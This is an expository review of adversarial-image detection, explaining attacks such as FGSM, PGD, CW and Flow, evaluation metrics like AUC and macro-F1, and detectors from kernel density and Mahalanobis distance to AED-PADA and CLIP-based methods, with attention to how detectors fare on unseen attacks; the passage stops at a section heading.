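# Detecting adversarial images with pre-trained vision-language encoders and with attack-specific features

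## What does an adversarial image detector do, and what is an unknown attack?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a computer program misreads it. People usually don't notice the change, but an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, may put the altered picture in the wrong class, often with high confidence. An adversarial image detector is a second program that sorts pictures into clean and adversarial, flagging the altered ones before the classifier's mistake does harm. It does not repair the picture or recover the correct class.

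Researchers have long built detectors from hand-designed measurements or from images made with particular attacks. Since 2025, several groups have instead used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, hoping that its broad training will help detect attacks that were not used to build the detector. How much it helps depends a good deal on what counts as a new attack and how one measures success.

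### Adversarial examples and their budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined adversarial examples as inputs with small, intentionally worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. If x is the clean image, treated as a list of numbers (one for each pixel in each of three colour channels), and δ is the list of changes to those numbers, then the adversarial example is x + δ. With no limit on δ, an attacker could replace the image with another, so most attacks limit the size of δ to a budget ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

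A common budget is 8/255. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for five of its seven attacks. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight of the original steps, or about 3% of the range. An attack can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can independently raise or lower every other value in the image by up to eight steps. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) limits most of its experiments to 16 steps, because people perceive changes of that size only as small noise, if at all.

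This kind of budget limits the largest change to any single value, known as the ℓ∞ norm or max-norm. Some attacks instead measure δ by its Euclidean length, the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives δ a Euclidean length of about 12. Changing only 148 values from zero to full brightness gives about the same length, but far exceeds a max-norm limit of 8/255.

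Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why small changes to an image can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. With m = 0.01 and the image above, shifts of 8/255 add up to about 47. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its shifts mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small shifts to add up in the same way.

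An image can be called adversarial even if it doesn't fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues use the term for every image they generate, although none of the attacks in their study is certain to succeed on a given image. Krakover and colleagues likewise define an adversarial example by the aim of changing the classifier's answer. A test set built on such a definition may contain failed attacks, and a detector that lets one through is counted as missing an adversarial image, even though that image would have done no harm.

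### What the attacks change in the image

Most of the attacks that recur in this literature use the classifier's gradient. For each value in the image, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would increase the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full budget in that direction, all in one step:

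x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the classifier's error on image x with correct label y. The result is a faint grain of even strength over the whole picture. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), point out that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Several attacks are elaborations of that step:

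- The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps, and after each one it pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The grain is finer than FGSM's and spoils the picture less at large budgets.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same kind of small steps, usually from a random starting point within the budget.
- RFGSM adds a random move to FGSM. MIM, also written MI-FGSM, adds momentum, so that each step keeps part of the direction of the earlier ones. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes both as extensions of FGSM.
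- DIM, or DI-FGSM, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, which helps the finished image to fool models other than the one the attacker used.

All six spread a noise-like pattern over the whole picture and change each pixel value by at most ε. TIM, or TI-FGSM, is a translation-invariant variant. It smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels so that the pattern still works when the picture shifts slightly, which also makes the pattern coarser. TIPIM, despite its similar name, comes from research on protecting faces from recognition systems. It alters a portrait so that a recognition system identifies the person as someone else, while keeping the portrait natural-looking.

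CW (named after Carlini and Wagner) and DeepFool search for the smallest change, usually measured by the ℓ2 norm, that flips the answer. CW minimises the squared size of δ plus a penalty that applies until a wrong class leads by a chosen margin. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest boundary between classes. Krakover and colleagues compared the altered pixels with the outlines in the original pictures and found that the changes from CW and DeepFool tended to follow the edges of objects, while those from FGSM, PGD, BIM and AutoAttack looked more like noise.

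AutoAttack is an ensemble of several attacks with no settings to tune, and the changes in the image come from whichever attack succeeded. Square, usually one of those attacks, is also used on its own. It recolours square patches at random and keeps the ones that increase the error, so it needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradient. Flow shifts pixels a short distance along a smooth field, which bends shapes slightly but hardly changes their colours. The size of δ is a poor guide to how visible this is, because moving a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel can greatly change the values along it without anyone noticing.

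The same attack name can refer to different attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, ran the standard AutoAttack on two of their datasets, but on the third, Tiny-ImageNet, they used a 20-step iterative fallback under the same name. To know which attack was used on a detector, a reader has to check the settings as well as the name.

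### Scores, thresholds and measures of success

A detector computes a score s(x) for each image and flags the image when the score reaches a threshold. The developer normally chooses the threshold using a separate set of images. An attack-trained detector gets its score from a model fitted to both clean and adversarial images. A clean-only detector is fitted to clean images alone, and its score measures how far a new image departs from them. With either type, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images.

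Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly. It depends heavily on the mix of clean and adversarial images. One test in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,999 clean faces and about 8,000 adversarial ones. A detector that flagged every image in that test would be 80% accurate, even though it couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

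Macro-F1 is harder to inflate in this way. It averages the F1 for clean images and the F1 for adversarial images, giving both equal weight regardless of how many images are in each class. The F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images the detector put in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of images belonging to the class that the detector put there). The detector that flags everything has an F1 of 89% on adversarial images and zero on clean ones, so its macro-F1 is 44%.

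The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags, and the true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it correctly flags. Plotting the two rates at every threshold traces a curve, and the area under it (AUC) does not depend on any one threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 89%. Random scores give 50% on average, and a value well below that means the detector tends to score clean images higher than adversarial ones.

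A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested several versions of their detector on PGD images. A pared-down version had an AUC of 94.69% but caught 74.10% of the attacks when the threshold was set to flag 5% of clean images. The full version had an AUC of 98.70% and caught 92.85% at the same false-positive rate.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, then among 100,000 images the full version would catch about 93 of the 100 attacks and flag nearly 5,000 clean images. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The accuracy, macro-F1 and AUC figures don't reflect this because they all come from test sets in which attacks are common.

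Studies also measure performance differently. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1, while Krakover and colleagues report AUC, as do Vashagh and Razavi-Far in most cases. A detector that scores 99% in one study is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 93% in another.

### How unknown is an unknown attack?

An attack is known to a detector if the developers used images made with that attack to train the detector, tune its settings or choose among versions of it. Otherwise, the attack is unknown. Tuning and selection count because they also add information about the attack to the detector, even if they don't change any network's weights.

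The distinction between known and unknown attacks is fairly clear, but unknown attacks vary widely in how much they resemble the ones a detector was trained on. PGD and BIM are almost the same attack. The software library in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD with a max-norm budget and no random start. Testing a BIM-trained detector on PGD therefore formally counts as testing it on an unknown attack, but in practice the attack is the same one with a different starting point. CW differs much more. It uses a different norm, looks for the smallest change rather than the strongest attack within a budget, and leaves a trace that follows edges.

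Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on one attack at a time and tested it on eight. When trained on BIM, it reached a macro-F1 of 99.02% on PGD and 89.02% on TIPIM, both of which count as unknown attacks. Training on TIM instead raised the TIPIM result to 96.69%, so performance on an unknown attack depends on how that attack relates to the training attack, as well as on how difficult it is to detect in general.

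An attack's similarity to the training attack is only a rough guide to how easily a detector will catch it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector on PGD and tested it on four other attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with one of their three encoders, the AUC was 95.07% for MI-FGSM, 96.60% for Flow and 90.35% for CW. I would expect MI-FGSM to be the easiest of the three to detect because it is very similar to PGD, but the AUC was higher for Flow, which warps the image instead of adding noise.

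Even a known attack can be new to a detector if it uses a different budget or a different target classifier, the model that the attacker set out to fool. Zhang and colleagues tested at budgets of both 5/255 and 10/255. Krakover and colleagues show FGSM images made from the same photographs against two classifiers, and the patterns of altered pixels are visibly different because each classifier has its own gradient. A claim that a detector handles unknown attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks it was trained on, and which budget and target classifier the researchers used to make them.

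### CLIP and its similarity score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents it. The text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length, so one can compare a picture directly with a phrase.

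The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their vector lengths. The value is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step they took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the similarity of every image with every text, about a billion combinations. Training then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others, which is why it is called "contrastive". The encoders only had to match each image with its text, not predict the text's exact words.

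After training, CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples of the classes. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP measures how similar the picture's embedding is to each prompt's embedding. It multiplies these similarities by a scale factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100 during training, and a softmax function converts the results into scores that add up to one. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the best version of CLIP classified 76.2% of pictures correctly without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training images.

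Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.24 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.21 to "a photo of a cat". With a scale of 100 these become 24 and 21, and the share for the dog is

e²⁴ / (e²⁴ + e²¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95

which leaves about 5% for the cat. Without the scale the split would be roughly 51 to 49. Two things follow from the arithmetic. The 95% expresses a preference between the prompts on offer, and a picture of a teapot would also get shares that add up to one. And small movements of the embedding have large effects: if the first similarity fell by 0.015 and the second rose by as much, the two classes would be level.

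The same system can serve as a detector if the prompts describe clean and altered images instead of dogs and cats. Developers may leave the encoders frozen (their weights unchanged) or fine-tune the system by adding a small trainable network, called an adapter, or by replacing words in the prompts with trainable vectors. The wording of prompts matters even in ordinary classification. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by putting the class name into the phrase "A photo of a {label}." An encoder trained on captions can also register changes that people cannot see. Krakover and colleagues found that FGSM images made to fool another classifier had measurably different CLIP embeddings from their clean originals.

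### CLIP as inspector and CLIP as target

For that last finding, Krakover and colleagues made their adversarial images against four ordinary classifiers and used CLIP only to inspect the results. Such an attacker need not know that CLIP is involved and does not deliberately move the image's CLIP embedding. The embedding is still likely to move somewhat, because images made to fool one model often fool others too, as Kurakin and colleagues note. How far it moves depends on the attack and the classifier it targeted.

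In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiments, the attacker targets CLIP itself, with full access to the model, and alters the image until its similarities to prompts such as "a photo of a ship" favour a wrong class. The detector then takes its measurements from the same frozen model. Because the attack has to shift the embedding that the detector examines, it should leave a more direct trace than an attack on an unrelated classifier. However, the attacker already has the detector's encoder and would need to learn only the remaining parts to target both CLIP and the detector.

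So a detection rate from one situation is weak evidence about the other. Zhang and colleagues do not name the classifier that their adversarial faces were meant to fool, so it is unclear which situation their results apply to.

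## Why do detectors built around known attacks fail on new ones?

Before researchers turned to CLIP, most detectors took their measurements from the target classifier. Five detectors from 2017 and 2018 established this approach, and later studies still use some of them as baselines. They rely on general ideas about what makes an adversarial image unusual, and most of these ideas are not specific to any attack. Developers usually introduce attack examples later, when they turn a measurement into a decision.

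### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the assumption that natural images occupy only a thin, curved region in the space of all possible images, called the data manifold, and that an attack pushes an image off it. They looked for the displacement in the classifier's last hidden layer, the list of numbers φ(x) from which the network computes its answer. If the classifier puts image x in class t, its kernel density is

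K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t. A training image very close to x adds nearly one to the sum and a distant one adds almost nothing, so a low total means that few real members of the class resemble x. The width σ sets how close counts as close.

Density misses an attack that lands right beside the training images of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second measurement, based on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Developers normally use dropout only during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied:

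U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

Here ŷᵢ is the output of run i, ȳ is the average output and T is 50. If every run gives the same output, U is zero.

A developer can compute both measurements without adversarial images. Only the last step needs them, to train a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) that combines the two numbers. Feinman and colleagues made these examples by attacking the training images with FGSM, BIM, CW and JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and labelled the results as adversarial. When they tested on the same attacks, the AUC was 92.59% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85.54% on CIFAR-10. The paper calls the method "oblivious to the attack algorithm", which is fair for the two measurements but not for the regression, because it was trained on all four attacks.

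Combining uncertainty and density can be fragile. Feinman and colleagues ran BIM in two versions, one that stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake and one that continued well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the short version raised an image's uncertainty in 83.4% of cases and the long version in only 4.0%, because an image pushed deep into the wrong class gave steadier outputs than the clean original. Density was still a useful signal on the long version, falling in 98.8% of cases, but a detector that had learned from the short version to treat high uncertainty as a warning would have taken the long version's low uncertainty as a sign that the image was clean.

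### A detector network on inner activations

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, let training find the measurement. They attached a small network to one of the layers of a finished classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the new branch to output p, the probability that the input is adversarial. Their training set paired every original image, labelled y = 0, with an adversarial version of it, labelled y = 1. Training minimised the cross-entropy

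L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

so an adversarial image adds 0.11 to the loss if the branch outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1.

This kind of detector learns from labelled attack examples and can't be built without them. Feinman and colleagues objected at the time that such training covers only a subset of the possible attacks, and nobody knows how large that subset is relative to the whole. The same objection applies to their own regression, but it uses only two measurements, so it is far less able to fit the details of an attack.

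### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives attackers room to work. Their detector removes some of it and compares the classifier's answers before and after. If f(x) is the list of class probabilities for an image and q(x) is the squeezed image, one can write the comparison as

s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(q(x))‖₁

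which adds up the absolute differences in probability. The score is near 0 when the two answers agree and reaches 2 when all the probability moves to other classes.

One way to squeeze an image is to reduce its bit depth, which sets the number of levels available for each colour value. With 3 bits instead of 8, there are eight levels, about 36 of the original steps apart. A red value of 120 rounds to 109, as does every value from 112 to 127. That range covers nearly all the values an attacker could reach by changing the original by up to eight steps. A value that starts close to the midpoint between two levels can still be changed enough to round to a different level. The other squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks.

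A developer can set the threshold using only clean images, by measuring how much the model's answers on them normally change after squeezing. The choice of squeezer, however, draws on knowledge of attacks, because each squeezer removes a particular kind of change. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports that the two squeezers worked very well against FGSM and JSMA, and that the detector's accuracy on CW images was 98.80% for MNIST and 87.50% for CIFAR-10. An attack whose changes survive the squeezing would keep the score low. Flow could plausibly do this, because it bends shapes slightly and rounding the colours does not straighten them.

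### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a detector based on density can miss an adversarial example. They constructed an example in which a normal point and an adversarial one had the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but differed in how quickly the number of neighbours grew with distance.

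In a space of m dimensions, the volume within a radius r grows as rᵐ. Halving the radius keeps a quarter of evenly spread neighbours in two dimensions but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. So if most of a point's neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, the space around it has many dimensions. Ma and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

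LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

Suppose the four nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives −0.693, −0.511, −0.223 and 0. Their average is −0.357, and the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality is the negative reciprocal of that, about 2.8. If the farthest neighbour stays at 1.0 but the others are at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the average is −0.095 and the estimate is about 10.5.

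Adversarial images should score high because an attack can change every pixel independently, which pushes the image off the low-dimensional manifold and into the much larger space around it. Ma and colleagues measured the score at each layer of the classifier, finding each image's neighbours in batches of as few as 100 training images.

Ma and colleagues also trained their detector on labeled attack examples. For every batch of clean images, they made an adversarial copy and a copy with random noise of the same size, then trained a classifier to separate the adversarial images from the other two groups. They ran the attacks at their default settings and presented the detector as a proof of concept. They suggested that LID values from a simple attack could help detect more complex ones.

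### Mahalanobis distance

The features in a network's layers vary a good deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ordinary Euclidean distance ignores this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift relative to the normal variation in its direction. They computed the average features μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, then scored an image by its distance to the nearest class:

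M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between them. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second. M is the negative of that squared distance, so a low M is suspicious.

Up to here the method needs only clean images with class labels. Two refinements open the door to attack examples. Lee and colleagues first nudge the image towards its nearest class,

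x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓM(x))

which is FGSM turned to the opposite purpose, since it makes the image look more normal. The nudge helps to separate normal images from abnormal ones, and its size ε is a setting to tune. They then compute a score M_ℓ at each layer ℓ and add the scores up as Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ. The layer weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression trained on labelled validation images, which in the attack experiments include adversarial ones.

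On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, the detector caught 95.8% of CW images and LID caught 82.9%, each while flagging 5% of clean images. Lee and colleagues also claimed that a detector tuned on FGSM alone could detect BIM, DeepFool and CW. If that held generally, it would hardly matter that the method uses a few attack examples.

### A boundary fitted to one pattern

According to Zhang and colleagues, a detector trained to separate clean images from one type of attack learns a boundary that suits that attack, and images from other attacks may fall on either side of it. Metzen and colleagues had earlier measured this effect on ten ImageNet classes by training a detector on one attack at a time and testing it on the others. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with guessing at 50%.

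| Trained on | FGSM | BIM (ℓ∞) | BIM (ℓ2) | DeepFool (ℓ2) | DeepFool (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| BIM (ℓ∞) | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| BIM (ℓ2) | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool (ℓ2) | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

The detector trained on the ℓ2 version of BIM scored 90% on that version but 61% on the ℓ∞ version, which differs only in the norm. Transfer also depended on direction. A detector trained on FGSM scored 61% on DeepFool (ℓ2), while one trained on DeepFool (ℓ2) scored 84% on FGSM.

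Training on DeepFool does not reliably produce a detector that works on other attacks. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks, while those trained on BIM did fairly well on DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on whether different attacks produce consistent perturbations out of the many possible ones. A developer can't check this for an attack that nobody has published yet.

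A detector trained without attack examples can also fail on new attacks if its measurement responds to only one family of them. Krakover and colleagues used a wavelet-based estimate of image noise as one of their baselines. On images made to fool a ResNet34 classifier, its AUC was 99.58% for FGSM and 97.42% for PGD, but about 50% for CW and DeepFool. The estimate picks up fine grain, and CW and DeepFool leave little of it.

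### Settings tuned for each attack

Krakover and colleagues also tested the claim about FGSM almost directly. They re-implemented the Mahalanobis detector on Tiny-ImageNet in two versions, one tuned separately for each attack and one that assumed no knowledge of the attack. Each cell below gives the AUC in per cent, first for the tuned version and then for the other. They left out AutoAttack for two classifiers because of the computation it required.

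| Target classifier | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | CW | DeepFool | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 67.1 → 67.1 | 99.9 → 82.9 | 99.2 → 81.6 | 99.8 → 78.6 | 55.3 → 54.7 | 55.4 → 55.1 | 62.1 → 50.0 | 77.0 → 67.2 |
| ResNet34 | 91.9 → 91.9 | 91.5 → 13.1 | 85.1 → 29.3 | 77.3 → 18.6 | 71.0 → 38.6 | 68.6 → 38.2 | 67.2 → 42.6 | 78.9 → 38.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 61.5 → 61.5 | 61.9 → 60.6 | – | 62.5 → 60.5 | 63.8 → 47.1 | 63.6 → 48.3 | 69.1 → 51.9 | 63.7 → 55.0 |
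| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 96.5 → 96.5 | 97.3 → 98.3 | – | 97.7 → 98.3 | 74.6 → 59.8 | 75.1 → 57.5 | 92.0 → 90.3 | 88.9 → 83.4 |

The worst case is ResNet34, where the average AUC fell from 78.94% to 38.92% and the AUC for PGD fell from 91.52% to 13.14%. An AUC of 13% means that in about 87 of every 100 pairs of one clean and one adversarial image, the clean image gets the more suspicious score. The detector still separates the two groups quite well but ranks them in the wrong order, so anyone who knew this could reverse the score and get an AUC of about 87%.

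In practice, nobody can know that the scores are reversed for PGD without examples of it, and flipping the score would turn the 92% for FGSM into 8%. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores might catch some of each attack, but it would cause more false alarms. The reversal may come from the effect that Feinman and colleagues saw with the long version of BIM. An attack with many steps can move an image so far into the wrong class that it looks more typical than many clean images, whereas a single FGSM step may leave it between classes.

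The average fell less on the other classifiers. On ConvNeXt-Tiny it went from 88.85% to 83.43%, and nearly all of the loss came from CW and DeepFool. The results for PGD and BIM improved slightly without tuning. So tuning on one attack can carry over to related attacks, at least on some classifiers, and the claim by Lee and colleagues partly holds up.

The FGSM figures are identical in both versions on every classifier. The most likely explanation is that the "untuned" detector was tuned on FGSM, as Lee and colleagues had proposed. If so, FGSM is a known attack for both versions, and the untuned detector's averages overstate how well it detects new attacks. Without FGSM, the untuned detector's average on ResNet34 is about 30%.

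ResNet34 may not be typical. Krakover and colleagues note that it classified Tiny-ImageNet less accurately than the other three networks, and poorly formed classes are a weak basis for measuring distances to class averages. They included it because Lee and colleagues had designed the Mahalanobis detector for networks of that kind. They also ran the comparison to test their own detector, A4D. On DeiT-Small, the Mahalanobis detector reached only 63.72% when tuned on attack examples, so the distance measurement was weak on that network even with those examples available.

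### Dependence on one classifier's layers

Kernel density, LID, the Mahalanobis distance and the detector network all use the inner layers of the target classifier, so replacing the classifier means refitting the detector. *AED-PADA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained detectors on attacks against one network and tested them on attacks against another. It had to leave out LID and the Mahalanobis distance, which could not run because the two networks' layers have different sizes. Feature squeezing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it is easier to move to a new classifier.

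The problem can arise even when the classifier stays the same, because an attacker may create the images on a different network and rely on them to fool this one too. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found LID ineffective on such images in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also reported limits when the attacks varied in confidence, the margin by which the wrong class has to lead. Ma and colleagues had left this to future work. Both findings concern attacks that a developer would have listed as known.

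### A threshold that no longer fits

A detector can score every image from a new attack higher than any clean image and still miss the attack every time if its threshold was set for a known attack. Suppose clean images score between 0.1 and 0.4 and images from the known attack score between 0.8 and 0.9, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.6. If images from a new attack score between 0.45 and 0.55, the AUC is 100% but the detector flags none of them. The comparison of the two Mahalanobis versions uses only AUC, so it can't reveal this failure.

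Detectors may fail when the attacker's budget changes. Peng and colleagues trained detectors on attacks with a budget of 2, meaning that each colour value changed by at most 2 of the 255 steps, then tested them at other budgets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the LID detector fell from 84.4% at the training budget to 56.2% at a budget of 1, where the changes are fainter. It also fell to 71.0% at a budget of 4, although larger changes should leave more of a trace. A badly placed boundary between clean and adversarial scores would explain that drop, but accuracy alone can't show whether the detector also got worse at ranking adversarial images above clean ones.

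Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on small perturbation budgets generally worked on larger ones, but not the other way round. Training on the faintest changes can also fail, however. On ImageNet, a detector trained on the ℓ2 version of BIM at its smallest budget did no better than chance, even on the attack it had trained on. A detector trained at three times that budget identified the same faint images with 78% accuracy, so the images did contain a detectable signal that the first detector had not learned to find.

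### Training on a chosen spread of attacks

If one attack gives too narrow a view, the obvious remedy is to train on several. Peng and colleagues tried to choose them systematically. Their method, AED-PADA, begins with ten attacks and trains an encoder to place images from the same attack close together and images from different attacks far apart. It then groups the attacks by how much their features overlap and picks one from each group, favouring combinations with a high coverage score:

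coverage = (sum of the spreads of the chosen attacks) / (distance between the chosen attacks and all ten)

The score rises when the chosen attacks each take up more of the feature space and when together they resemble the full set.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier, the method sorted the attacks into three groups and selected DIM, BIM and CW. The grouping depends on the network as well as the attacks. PGD and BIM, which are nearly the same algorithm, fell into different groups on ResNet-18 but the same group on VGG-16.

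The second stage trains the detector on the chosen attacks with the loss

L = L_cls + λL_d + γL_disc

L_cls is the usual cross-entropy on labelled clean and adversarial images. The other two terms use an additional set of images, half clean and half adversarial, with 500 from each of the ten attacks. L_d brings the features of each chosen attack closer to those of this broader set. The method trains one classifier for each chosen attack, and L_disc reduces disagreement between these classifiers on the broader set. AED-PADA therefore trains on images from all ten attacks, even though only three supply its labelled examples. The detector also applies three fixed filters to each image, which keep fine detail and remove smooth areas.

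Peng and colleagues compared AED-PADA with five older detectors on seven other attacks. They trained each older detector on one attack at a time, averaging the results over the ten possible choices, and separately on the attacks that AED-PADA had chosen. The table includes four of the five older detectors and gives average accuracy in per cent on ResNet-18. The steganalysis detector borrows methods for finding messages hidden in images, and the sentiment-analysis detector treats the classifier's layers as a sequence of words.

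| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, one attack → chosen attacks | 84.4 → 76.7 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 54.0 → 59.4 |
| Mahalanobis, one attack → chosen attacks | 69.6 → 68.7 | 63.1 → 60.5 | 54.4 → 55.2 |
| Steganalysis, one attack → chosen attacks | 85.2 → 86.1 | 81.0 → 84.2 | 84.5 → 93.4 |
| Sentiment analysis, one attack → chosen attacks | 87.9 → 92.7 | 74.8 → 72.4 | 86.2 → 67.9 |
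| AED-PADA | 94.7 | 94.3 | 99.7 |

AED-PADA came first on all three datasets. But a wider choice of attacks did not reliably help the other detectors, and LID did almost eight points worse on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to having less training data in the second arrangement and partly to a poor fit between LID and the chosen attacks.

Experiments in the AED-PADA paper suggest that the choice of attacks accounts for only part of the method's lead. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 93.5% with three attacks from the same group, and from 92.4% to 94.7% with attacks from different groups. On VGG-16 the two ranges were nearly the same, at 87.1% to 88.0% and 87.4% to 88.3%. Even with the worst selection of attacks, AED-PADA did better than LID or the Mahalanobis distance did with any of the training arrangements in the comparison, so much of the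 gain must come from the features and the rest of the training method.

AED-PADA also does not depend on one classifier's layers. When Peng and colleagues trained it on attacks against ResNet-18 and tested it on attacks against VGG-16, it averaged 89.3% accuracy, and with the two classifiers swapped it averaged 91.6%. Accuracy was lower on new kinds of pictures, at 83.0% when they trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN.

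The seven "unseen" test attacks resemble the training attacks. All seven use the classifier's gradient and limit the largest change to any value, and several are derived from training attacks. For example, APGD is a version of PGD, and VMI-FGSM builds on MI-FGSM. None resembles Flow or Square. Even on these similar attacks, some results were weak. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, AED-PADA was only 65.8% accurate on SSA, which randomly alters an image's frequency content while computing gradients.

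Later work has focused less on choosing which attacks to train on and more on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues returned to training on one attack at a time, starting from CLIP, and lost little accuracy on closely related attacks. Krakover and colleagues used no labelled attack examples for training. Neither group compared its method with AED-PADA, so it remains unclear whether using a broadly trained encoder helps more with unfamiliar attacks than choosing the training set well.

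## Can handcrafted features carry over to new attacks after all?

The best recent evidence that handcrafted features can carry over to new attacks comes from *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its detector, also called FeatureLens, reduces each image to 51 handcrafted features and passes them to a small classifier. The detector is attack-trained, but it seems to perform almost as well when the attack changes. Across three kinds of classifier and four training attacks, average accuracy in the transfer tests ranged from 92% to 98%, and average AUC was always above 98%.

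FeatureLens measures only the image, so a developer doesn't have to refit it when the target classifier changes. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) had already taken this approach, training simple classifiers on the full frequency spectrum of each colour channel. That spectrum takes thousands of numbers even for a small picture, while FeatureLens summarises it in nine.

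### What the 51 features measure

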